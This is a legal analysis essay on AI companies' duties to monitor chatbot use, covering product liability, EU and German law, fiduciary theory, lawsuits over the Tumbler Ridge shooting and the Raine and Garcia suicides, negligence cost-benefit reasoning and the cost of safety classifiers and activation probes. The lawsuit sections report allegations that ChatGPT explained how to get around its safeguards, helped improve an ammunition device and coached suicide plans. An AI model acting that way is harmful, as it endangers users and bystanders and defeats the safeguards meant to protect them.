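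An AI company would fall between the radio station and Apple. It doesn't invite people to commit crimes the way the station in effect invited a race, but its model may do more than carry a video call. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, which makes it hard for them to call that misuse unforeseeable. OpenAI's published case studies of scams are similar evidence that misuse is foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues also expect states to disagree about AI companies' liability, as they have about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

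The argument that a developer enabled a user's harmful act would support a duty to monitor most strongly when the company had a warning. If software repeatedly flags an account for planning violence and the model keeps helping, the company continues to provide help after it had reason to stop. Without a flag, the plaintiff would have to show that reasonable monitoring software would have raised one. The company may also invoke Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others.

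### A manufacturer's duties after sale

So far the danger has come mostly from particular users. Sometimes it comes from the product itself, as when long conversations with a model tend to reinforce delusions. For physical products, many US courts require manufacturers to warn about dangers they learn of after sale. The American Law Institute set out the rule in section 10 of its 1998 Restatement on product liability. A seller must give a warning if a reasonable seller would, which requires four things:

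- The seller knows about a substantial risk that the product will hurt people or damage property, or reasonably should know about it.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied this test to a golf car. Roderick Jenks fell off the back of one at a racetrack in 2006 and was badly hurt. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had written to the manufacturer, Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back of its cars. A lawyer at Textron asked for details but apparently didn't pass the letter on within the company. The court predicted that New Hampshire would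 adopt section 10 and let the plaintiffs present their evidence at trial, but it did not decide whether Textron was liable.

Textron's unshared letter is like a flag that somebody reads but nobody acts on. It is harder to say whether a manufacturer must look for dangers before anyone reports them, though "should know" suggests that it sometimes must. In *Feldman v Lederle*, a New Jersey case about a prescription drug, the court held that drug makers must warn of dangers they should have known about from reasonably obtainable information. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* quotes the decision as applying this duty to what a maker learns, or should have learned, after the sale.

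The Restatement's drafters were wary of a duty to monitor because they thought that constantly monitoring products in the field was usually too burdensome. *Proximity-Driven Liability* argues that this objection is weaker for connected products, since their makers already monitor them, can often identify the users and can contact them cheaply. The argument is even stronger for a hosted chatbot. OpenAI can learn from its records that a warning is needed and show it to a user during a conversation.

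Section 10 may not apply to software, because it covers products and, as Ramakrishnan notes, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if it applies, a warning may not help someone in a delusion, who may need a model that behaves differently. *Proximity-Driven Liability* reports that courts have repeatedly refused to make manufacturers recall or refit old products, with a few exceptions such as aircraft, whose makers kept advising their customers after sale. But the article also suggests that a company in a sense sells its software again each time it updates it. A chatbot company could then be liable for defects in the current version without any special duty to fix an old one.

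Section 10 would require a company to monitor for dangers in its product. It could learn that long conversations are dangerous, for example, by studying a sample of them, or summaries with the names removed. It would not have to read every flag in time to stop a particular user, so it could meet this duty and still have 300,000 unread flags.

### Germany and the European Union

German law goes further and explicitly includes product monitoring in a manufacturer's ordinary duty of care. The courts developed this duty, the *Produktbeobachtungspflicht*, from the general negligence provision in section 823 of the Civil Code. The manufacturer must collect and assess complaints (passive monitoring) and look for dangers in sources such as accident reports and technical literature (active monitoring). Once it finds a danger, it must respond, usually with a warning or a change to future products.

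In 1986, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a fatal crash of a Honda motorcycle fitted with another company's fairing. It held that a manufacturer may also have to watch for dangers from combining its product with other firms' accessories. By analogy, an AI developer might have to watch for dangers in apps that other companies build on its model. But the duty has limits. In a 2008 case about adjustable care beds, the same court held that the maker didn't have to pay to refit them, because a warning was enough to avert the danger.

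The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes liability strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, while American courts have left that question open. The damage can include medically recognized harm to psychological health, which American negligence law often excludes.

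The directive does not require companies to monitor their products, but it can make them liable for defects they failed to notice. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defense if the product is still under their control and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep it safe. A company that hosts its model has that control. If the model becomes dangerous and the company never notices, it can be liable for not fixing the model, no matter how reasonable its monitoring was.

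Companies will probably argue that a harmful answer isn't a defective product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot generates the advice itself, but courts have yet to decide whether that difference is enough to make harmful advice a product defect. It is also unclear whether slow human review would make the software defective, since the public may not be entitled to expect that anybody reads their conversations.

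### A duty to know

All these rules attach legal consequences to an injury. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer can wrong its users just by failing to find out what its product is doing to them. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest, such as a trustee managing money for a child. Lange thinks the developers of assistants that people use over long periods are fiduciaries too. They make decisions that affect their users' health and judgment, the users can't check those decisions, and the users come to rely on the developers. The relationship becomes fiduciary because the developer designs the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, and so commits to acting for the user.

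Lange derives an "obligation to know" from fiduciaries' duty to make informed decisions. Someone who slips into a delusion over several months may notice nothing from one exchange to the next, while the developer could see the pattern across many users. A developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't has breached its duty, even if no user is harmed or the harm is unavoidable. OpenAI's investigators were looking only for other problems, so on this view OpenAI was at fault if it could reasonably have searched for signs of distress.

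The duty is limited to reasonable inquiry, but Lange doesn't want developers to decide for themselves what is reasonable. Outsiders with no commercial tie to a developer should check its claims about cost, and they should have access to its monitoring systems and the right to publish what they find. Lange also considers a developer that designs its service so that it can't see harm and justifies this by citing users' privacy. The design breaches the duty if its purpose was to avoid knowing about harm, but not if the real reason was privacy. Because this depends on the developer's motives, Lange wants developers to document their decisions.

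The law supports Lange's claim that a duty can be breached without harm more firmly for disloyalty than for ignorance. His example is a trustee who invests a trust's money in a business from which she profits. She has breached her duty even if the investment does well, and courts can make disloyal fiduciaries hand over their gains without proof of loss. A trustee who is loyal but ill-informed usually has nothing to repay if her choices turn out well. Lange says explicitly that his proposals concern how companies organize themselves, not what an individual can win in court.

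Philosophers have long debated the related question of whether people are to blame for harm they cause through avoidable ignorance. In her 1983 article "Culpable Ignorance", Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor doesn't know that the treatment is dangerous, but would have known after reading the latest issue of a medical journal. Smith separated the "benighting act", here the failure to read the journal, from the wrongful act that the doctor later commits unwittingly. It is easy to blame the doctor for not reading the journal, but harder to explain why the doctor should also be blamed for the injury, since the treatment was meant to help the baby.

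Suppose two doctors skip the same issue of a medical journal, and only the second treats a premature baby that month and does harm as a result. Lange's duty applies to both, because the failure to learn is itself the breach. Negligence law holds only the second doctor liable. An AI company that decides not to sample its unflagged conversations is like a doctor who has skipped the journal and doesn't yet know who the next patient will be.

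Smith's example also suggests that ignorance is culpable when someone had reason to look, as the doctor had reason to think that the journal might contain something important. A company that had never heard of users becoming delusional would have had less reason to look for such cases. Since OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, it has been much harder for any large chatbot company to say that it had no reason to look.

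The fiduciary part of Lange's argument is more open to attack. In "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized legal scholar Jack Balkin's earlier proposal to treat companies such as Facebook as fiduciaries for their users. They argued that directors already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders, whose interests conflict with users' interests when the business makes money by holding people's attention. A doctor's income doesn't normally depend on holding patients' attention. Khan and Pozen also doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across a vast number of users, and feared that the reassuring label would weaken the case for stronger measures, such as limits on the companies' size or business models.

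Lange answers that his proposal is narrower, because it covers only extended use of AI assistants and is meant to complement regulation. But he says a general-purpose assistant qualifies if someone uses it for months, customizes it and trusts it with personal information. That could describe hundreds of millions of people, so enforcement would still be a problem. He accepts that the conflict of interest is real, and that a company must stop the conflicted activity if it can neither remove the conflict nor keep it from influencing its decisions. Few companies would agree to that voluntarily, and a court that was reluctant to find a duty in *Modisette* would be unlikely to impose it.

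The obligation to know might also not cover the people least able to protect themselves. In Lange's account, developers owe this obligation to their users, who chose the service and can leave it. Someone whom a user attacks has no relationship with the developer, and would still have to rely on section 7, *Tarasoff* or the law on enabling.

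## What are the lawsuits against AI companies testing?

Plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits in a California federal court argue that OpenAI should have protected the people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had no relationship with the company. Other plaintiffs are suing over an attack at Florida State University and over the suicides of chatbot users. Most of the plaintiffs' claims about monitoring remain allegations, though OpenAI has admitted a few important facts. No court has yet decided whether an AI company was negligent for monitoring its service too little.

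### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). The province sued OpenAI on September 21, according to Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). The local school district is also a plaintiff.

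Their main claim is that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police about an account it closed eight months before the attack. OpenAI admits, in O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government, that its reviewers considered referring the account to them in June 2025 and decided against it. Since somebody read the flag, any failure over this account was in how OpenAI responded.

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits claim that two employees who reviewed the user's account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, as McIntyre reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI maintains that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. Both could be true if the threshold required more than the reviewers' concern. A jury would then have to decide whether the threshold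 was reasonable.

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI would have needed a dedicated referral team if it had reported such accounts routinely. This allegation comes closest in the litigation to the question of scale. If OpenAI set a high threshold because it thought less specific threats were rarely serious, a jury could find that judgment about risk reasonable even though it turned out badly. But if OpenAI did so because it lacked the staff to handle more referrals, its monitoring capacity determined which threats the police heard about. The plaintiffs have not yet proved either explanation. Staffing plans and internal messages could show which is true, but OpenAI would normally have to hand them over only if the cases survive its attempts to end them.

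OpenAI's later decision to loosen its criteria could also become evidence. O'Leary explains that OpenAI's reviewers can now take into account that a user may be dangerous without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under a federal rule of evidence, plaintiffs can't use safety measures adopted after an injury to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise be afraid to improve. But the rule doesn't cover measures adopted before the injury. Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the new criteria were in use before February 10, the plaintiffs could ask why OpenAI didn't apply them to accounts it had recently banned for violence.

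OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after the shooting. It had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the system did not catch her. Having more people review flags would not have helped unless the software had first connected the two accounts.

The victims and their families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack. According to CP24, two Mother Jones articles reported that ChatGPT told the attacker how to get around its safeguards and later praised and helped improve an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If a jury believed this, OpenAI would look more like a company whose product added to the danger than one that only knew of a threat and stayed silent.

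### OpenAI's attempts to end the Tumbler Ridge cases

OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to Canada. It argued in its motions that the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools, which local courts and jurors were best placed to judge (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California. They added that if the case moved, some families might recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules.

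On November 18, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that the defendants had no duty to warn the police. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would give the plaintiffs a remedy. OpenAI can therefore win without showing that its reviewers made a sensible decision.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, compared OpenAI to the therapists in *Tarasoff*, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI answered that neither it, Altman nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI could find some support in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counselors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional.

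Even if ChatGPT were exactly like a therapist, a therapist's duty might not apply. OpenAI describes that duty as arising when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Press reports about the banned account mention scenarios of gun violence but no named target. The plaintiffs may do better to argue that OpenAI's own service increased the risk, which wouldn't require showing that ChatGPT resembles a therapist.

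OpenAI's other main argument is that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This defense is plausible against claims about what ChatGPT wrote, but much weaker against the claim that employees should have called the police, because that claim would be the same even if ChatGPT had refused every request.

As of December 8, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on dismissal. Her December 3 decision dealt only with OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's conversations secret. She rejected most of the request but allowed narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. The decision lets the public see more of what the company could have seen.

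In the same decision, Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a user who had said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". The model's behavior may therefore matter as much to these cases as the reviewers' does.

### Florida State University

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026, as Sutton reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

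OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a woman's suit over the FSU shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI cannot deny that its staff knew about the conversations, so it can argue only that they did not know enough or that the law did not require them to act on what they knew.

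If OpenAI is right about what it could have known, any failure in Florida was a failure to detect the danger, and the size of its review team is irrelevant. The plaintiffs would have to show that reasonable software would have recognized the danger. That is hard when each question in a plan is innocent on its own, since a hunter and a killer may ask the same thing about a gun. The plaintiffs would need evidence of what classifiers could do in early 2025 and of how many harmless users the same software would have flagged.

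OpenAI would have its own difficulty if the case reached trial. A company that has never sampled its unflagged conversations can say only that it didn't notice this plan, which doesn't show that nobody could have known about it. Sampling would let the company say how often its software misses a violent plan and argue that the misses were unavoidable.

The widow has replied that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on OpenAI's motion had been reported by early December.

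### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, with more than 50 percent confidence for 181 of them and more than 90 percent for 23. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

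These figures would be strong evidence that OpenAI had notice of the danger if the software produced the scores while Adam was alive. They don't show whether anyone read the flags, so this could have been either a review failure or a response failure. The parents also allege a detection failure, because the software gave a risk score of zero to the last photograph he uploaded, which showed the means of his suicide.

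OpenAI could argue that it could not have had people read every such message. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in early 2025. If 0.15 percent of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI later estimated, that was about 600,000 people a week. But presumably far fewer had 23 messages that the software flagged with near certainty. OpenAI could have counted the flags for each account and sent only the most urgent cases to reviewers.

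The parents' argument doesn't depend on reviewers, though. They point out that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted text, and they have asked the court to order that it end conversations about methods of self-harm in the same way, and that an independent monitor audit it regularly. Software can stop a million conversations almost as easily as one, so OpenAI's growth would be a poor excuse for not doing this. OpenAI's better objection is that cutting off someone in despair might leave them more isolated.

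OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide for years before using it, and that he had broken the terms of use by evading safeguards and using the service without a parent's consent.

Several similar suits are now part of a coordinated proceeding in California's state courts. In one of them, *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center sued on behalf of a woman whose son, Joshua, killed himself. They allege that OpenAI designed the model to remember past conversations, mirror users' emotions and keep them using it, and that over several months it coached him through a plan. On this theory, the product itself was dangerous, and monitoring was a way to discover the danger.

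### What courts have decided so far

The most informative ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including negligence.

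Florida recognizes a duty of care when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, and Conway accepted that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this standard. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design rather than ideas or expressions in the conversations. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and ways to report problems. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

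The Florida State plaintiffs can cite this order on both duty and free speech, but another trial judge need not follow it. The cases also differ, because Sewell used the app, while the people shot in Tallahassee were bystanders. Conway ruled only on Garcia's allegations. She did not find that Character Technologies had been careless or say how much monitoring would have been enough.

No jury will answer those questions in Garcia's case, because Character Technologies and Google told the court in January 2026 they had agreed to settle with her and several other families. Tech Justice Law, which helped represent her, still listed the case as active in February. The companies did not publish the terms, and a settlement does not admit liability or set a precedent.

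In one lawsuit, the estate of a ChatGPT user alleges that the chatbot drove him to murder his mother and kill himself. His mother's estate has sued separately in state court. In April 2026, a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. That ruling concerned the overlap between the two suits. If both continue, courts may have to decide, based on the same conversations, whether OpenAI owed a third party the same care as its own user.

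Courts have not yet decided whether an AI developer must tell the police about a dangerous user, whether it must look for such users, or whether a backlog of flags is evidence that it breached its duty. They could decide the first question in the Tumbler Ridge cases without deciding the other two, because OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations.

### Would more monitoring have prevented the harm?

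Plaintiffs who establish a duty and a breach must still prove causation. In the case of the banned Tumbler Ridge account, more reviewers would probably have changed nothing unless a staff shortage had influenced the company's threshold for reporting users. The plaintiffs' case depends on what would have happened if the company had called the police in June 2025.

The plaintiffs have reasonable evidence that a careful company would have called the police, if the two employees did recommend it. It is harder to show that a call would have prevented an attack eight months later. The police would have had to take the report seriously, find the user, and do something with a lasting effect, such as removing her access to guns. OpenAI has emphasized the role of local police, mental-health care and gun rules, so it might argue that these would not have stopped her even with a warning, and that the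 missing referral therefore made no difference.

But the failings of others do not automatically excuse OpenAI, because an injury can have several causes and a California jury can hold more than one party responsible for it. A report from OpenAI might have added little to what the police already knew, which would help OpenAI's defense, or it might have been the detail that persuaded them to act, which would help the plaintiffs. OpenAI does not publish the outcomes of its police referrals, so neither side can use its record to show how often a referral prevents violence.

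Bot Mutiny reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the attacker's prompts and suggested more than 500 times that she get professional help. OpenAI also says her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent after she complained about the model's newer, safer responses and said she would switch to another AI. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively.

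The refusals are good evidence that the safeguards often worked. But they don't show how often ChatGPT complied, or whether it complied when it mattered most, and one useful answer could outweigh many refusals. 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) observes that OpenAI's defense is not a denial that the chatbot produced the content at issue.

The figures may even help the plaintiffs' case on monitoring. A user whom ChatGPT has refused 1,800 times is not typical, and if the company can count the refusals for a court, it could perhaps have counted them at the time. The strength of this argument depends largely on how many of the refusals came from the second account and how many concerned violence.

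The fall in her use of ChatGPT weakens the argument that its answers caused the attack, since she had mostly stopped using it by then. But it has little effect on the argument about the police, who could have visited her whichever chatbot she was using.

In *Raine*, a bigger review team might have made no difference, because even a reviewer who read all 377 flagged messages would have had few ways to help. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and it did not yet offer alerts to parents. To prove causation, Adam's parents probably have to challenge those policies or show that a differently designed model would have kept him safer.

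The parents also face an old rule that suicide is usually the person's own act and breaks the chain of causation. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the defendant's conduct produced an uncontrollable impulse or the defendant had a duty to prevent that very harm. The parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI's evidence of his earlier suicidal thoughts suggests another cause, but also that he was especially vulnerable to a chatbot that behaved as they describe.

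The requirement to show a more than 50 percent chance of prevention is especially hard to meet in claims about monitoring, which usually prevents only some harms. Suppose an AI company's users commit 100 attacks, and a proper review team would have stopped 30 of them. If nobody can tell which 30, each victim can show only a 30 percent chance that review would have prevented the attack, and all 100 lose in court. Some states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival when a doctor is careless, but courts rarely extend this rule beyond medicine. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a California appeals court rejected it even in a medical case.

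### Suits that don't wait for a victim's claim

Governments can sometimes avoid having to prove causation. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, which lets the state ask a court to declare a practice unlawful and forbid it. To get such an order, the state would have to prove that OpenAI treated consumers unfairly or misled them, but not that another reviewer would have saved a particular person. British Columbia's suit alleges negligence, so the province has to prove causation, as the families do.

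Private plaintiffs can ask for orders as well. In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for an emergency restraining order (Edelson PC, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order*, 2026). Such an order can require a company to act before another injury occurs, whereas damages come only after one. But a plaintiff normally has to show that she herself is in danger, so a court could order OpenAI to deal with one account without considering how many others the company had not reviewed.

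## How much monitoring does reasonable care require?

A court must decide how many accounts a careful company would have reviewed before it can fault a company for the accounts it didn't review. The usual American test for reasonable care comes from a case about a barge that sank because nobody was aboard to notice a leak.

### An unattended barge

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Five other barges lay beside it in a row stretching into the river. A tug, the *Carroll*, came to pull out a barge at the next pier, and its crew had to remove a line that connected the barges at the two piers. Two men from the tug checked and adjusted the *Anna C*'s ropes, then threw off the line. Soon afterward the ropes gave way. Wind and tide carried all six barges downriver until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom.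 The barge tipped over, dumped the flour and sank.

The barge's owner, the Conners Marine Company, supplied an attendant, known as a bargee, for the working day. He had gone ashore the previous evening and had been away for 21 hours when the barges broke loose. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but nobody was aboard to see the leak and call them.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit treated a barge's collision and its sinking separately. The absence of the bargee, the barge's attendant, did not cause the collision, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest he made about the ropes. Conners, the barge's owner, could therefore recover all its collision losses from the companies responsible for the tug. But a bargee on board would have found the hole and called for help, so if his absence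 was careless, Conners had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. An AI company with too few reviewers could make the same distinction between harm that a reviewer would have prevented and harm that would have happened anyway.

Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on three things that change with time and place: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if

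B < P × L.

The court put no numbers into this formula, but reasoned that an accident was fairly likely because the days were short, the harbor was crowded, and wartime crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry. The burden was modest, since the court required an attendant only during daylight working hours. The attendant could go ashore at times, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and the court left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. The bargee in this case had no such excuse for his absence and had made up a story about where he was.

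United States v. Carroll Towing, the
 case that gave negligence law the Hand formula, required only part-time monitoring, when the danger was greatest. By analogy, an AI company might need more reviewers in the weeks after it releases a new model or feature than once it knows how people use it.

### Weighing one precaution at a time

The formula compares the burden of a particular precaution with the harm that this precaution would have avoided. If it would have cut the probability of an injury from P₀ to P₁, reasonable care requires it when

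B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

The legal scholar Mark Grady observes in *The American Negligence Rule* (2019) that since the early days of modern negligence law, courts and litigants have focused on specific precautions the defendant did not take. A plaintiff who can't name one often loses without a trial. In a monitoring case, the plaintiff would propose a precaution the company could have added, and the court would ask what it would have cost and what it would have prevented.

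In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company is deciding how many reviewers to hire. Each reviewer costs $100,000 a year, and a typical injury results in $2 million in damages. The first 100 reviewers read the most alarming flags, so they prevent far more injuries than the next 100.

| Reviewers | Yearly cost | Injuries prevented | Value of those injuries | Does reasonable care require them? |
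|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | $10 million | 20 | $40 million | Yes |
| Next 100 | $10 million | 4 | $8 million | No |

A court that looked only at totals would misjudge how much monitoring reasonable care requires. Together, the 200 reviewers cost $20 million and prevent $48 million of harm, so the whole team looks worthwhile even though the second 100 reviewers cost more than the harm they prevent. Looking only at totals can also excuse a company that does too little. Suppose it employs the first 100 reviewers but refuses to buy a $500,000 tool for recognizing banned users who return, which would prevent one injury a year. The $40 million of harm that the reviewers already prevent does not justify refusing to buy the tool.

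The result for the second 100 reviewers is sensitive to the estimates, as the next table shows by changing one at a time.

| Changed estimate | Harm the second 100 would prevent | Their cost | Does reasonable care require them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each injury is worth $3 million | $12 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Users double, and so do the injuries prevented | $16 million | $10 million | Yes |
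| Each reviewer costs $70,000 | $8 million | $7 million | Yes |
| Better software prevents half of these injuries first | $4 million | $10 million | No |

The second row describes the chatbot company that doubled its users. A review team that was large enough one year can be too small the next. (Whether a court could also fault the company for growing is a separate question.)

The value of an injury is probably the most contentious estimate. Some philosophers object to weighing lives against money. Grady replies that anyone who does something risky, such as driving fast on a freeway, already puts an implicit price on other people's safety, and that courts only ask whether the price is reasonable. If the invented company knows that the second 100 reviewers would prevent four injuries and declines to spend $10 million on those reviewers, it has implicitly valued each injury at less than $2.5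 million, which a jury might accept for broken bones but not for deaths.

The burden of monitoring also includes more than reviewers' wages. More reviewers read more private conversations, and they may send the police to the homes of more innocent people. A court could reasonably count both effects as part of the burden.

Jurors in an ordinary negligence case never see the formula. The judge asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done. *Carroll Towing* was an admiralty case, a dispute under the law of ships, and had no jury. Grady argues that in cases with juries, judges use cost-benefit reasoning mainly to stop jurors from demanding too much. A judge could throw out a verdict against the company for not hiring the second 100 reviewers. But if jurors forgave it for not hiring the first 100, the judge would probably let the verdict stand, unless the company had deliberately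 created a large risk. In practice, the formula limits how much monitoring a jury can require, but does less to stop a jury from accepting too little.

### When the whole industry does too little

An AI company might respond that it has as many reviewers as its competitors. Hand dealt with a similar defense 15 years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather around midnight. A gale blew up the next day, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey.

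The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio at ten in the morning and ten at night. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater that afternoon, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast predicted worse weather. The captains of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither forecast because their radios, which were their own property and "partly a toy", did not work. The captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a report like the evening one.

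In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one tug line supplied them to its vessels. A suitable set was cheap, was reliable if maintained, and gave the barges great protection. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device and that "courts must in the end say what is required."

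Because some companies had thought radios necessary, Hand could also say that they were right and the others "too slack". On this reasoning, one AI developer can raise the standard for the rest. If it publishes a cheap way to screen for a danger, its competitors will have trouble claiming that nobody knew how to do it.

Human review is harder to judge by comparison with what others did. The tows at the breakwater showed what careful captains did with the same forecast on the same day, and Hand remarked that courts seldom have such good evidence. A plaintiff suing an AI company would want to show that a competitor's reviewers had caught similar threats and prevented the harm. As long as developers publish no counts of flags or reviewers, the plaintiff could get that comparison only through the lawsuit, if at all.

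### The falling cost of automated screening

The burden of screening by software is easier to estimate because AI laboratories have published figures on computing costs and refusals, which include wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

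A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described another Anthropic system that needs much less computation. A small program called a probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful from the language model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it works. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. It sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the full system marked 0.05 percent of queries for refusal.

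The new system used about 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. If the older classifiers still added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run a model, the new system would add less than 1 percent. This estimate is rough because the two papers tested different models.

Other developers report similar savings. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) estimates that having a second, equally capable model read every interaction could double the cost, whereas a probe costs far less. At the company Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe to detect hacking (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Running the probe on one extra processor slowed the model's output by 0.6 percent. The probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages when they set it to flag no more than 5 percent of a set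 of harmless but difficult examples.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $1 billion a year on computing. Screening that added 23.7 percent to that bill would cost $237 million, and at $2 million an injury it would have to prevent 119 injuries a year to be worth it. Screening that added 1 percent would cost $10 million and break even at five injuries. For a hosted service with many users, leaving out the 1 percent screening is starting to look negligent, as sending a tug to sea without a radio was in The T.J. Hooper.

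Extra refusals have also become less common. If each of the chatbot company's 10 million daily conversations counted as one query, a rate of 0.38 percent would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day, and 0.05 percent would mean 5,000. Some of those refusals would be correct. Most of the others would only annoy someone, but some could stop a chemist or a security engineer from doing legitimate work.

Human review hasn't become cheaper in the same way. If the company installed only a probe and sent everything it flagged to its staff, a flag rate of 5.5 percent would give them 550,000 exchanges a day. They can read 10,000, so the backlog would grow by 540,000 a day. Anthropic's system is affordable because software also does the second check.

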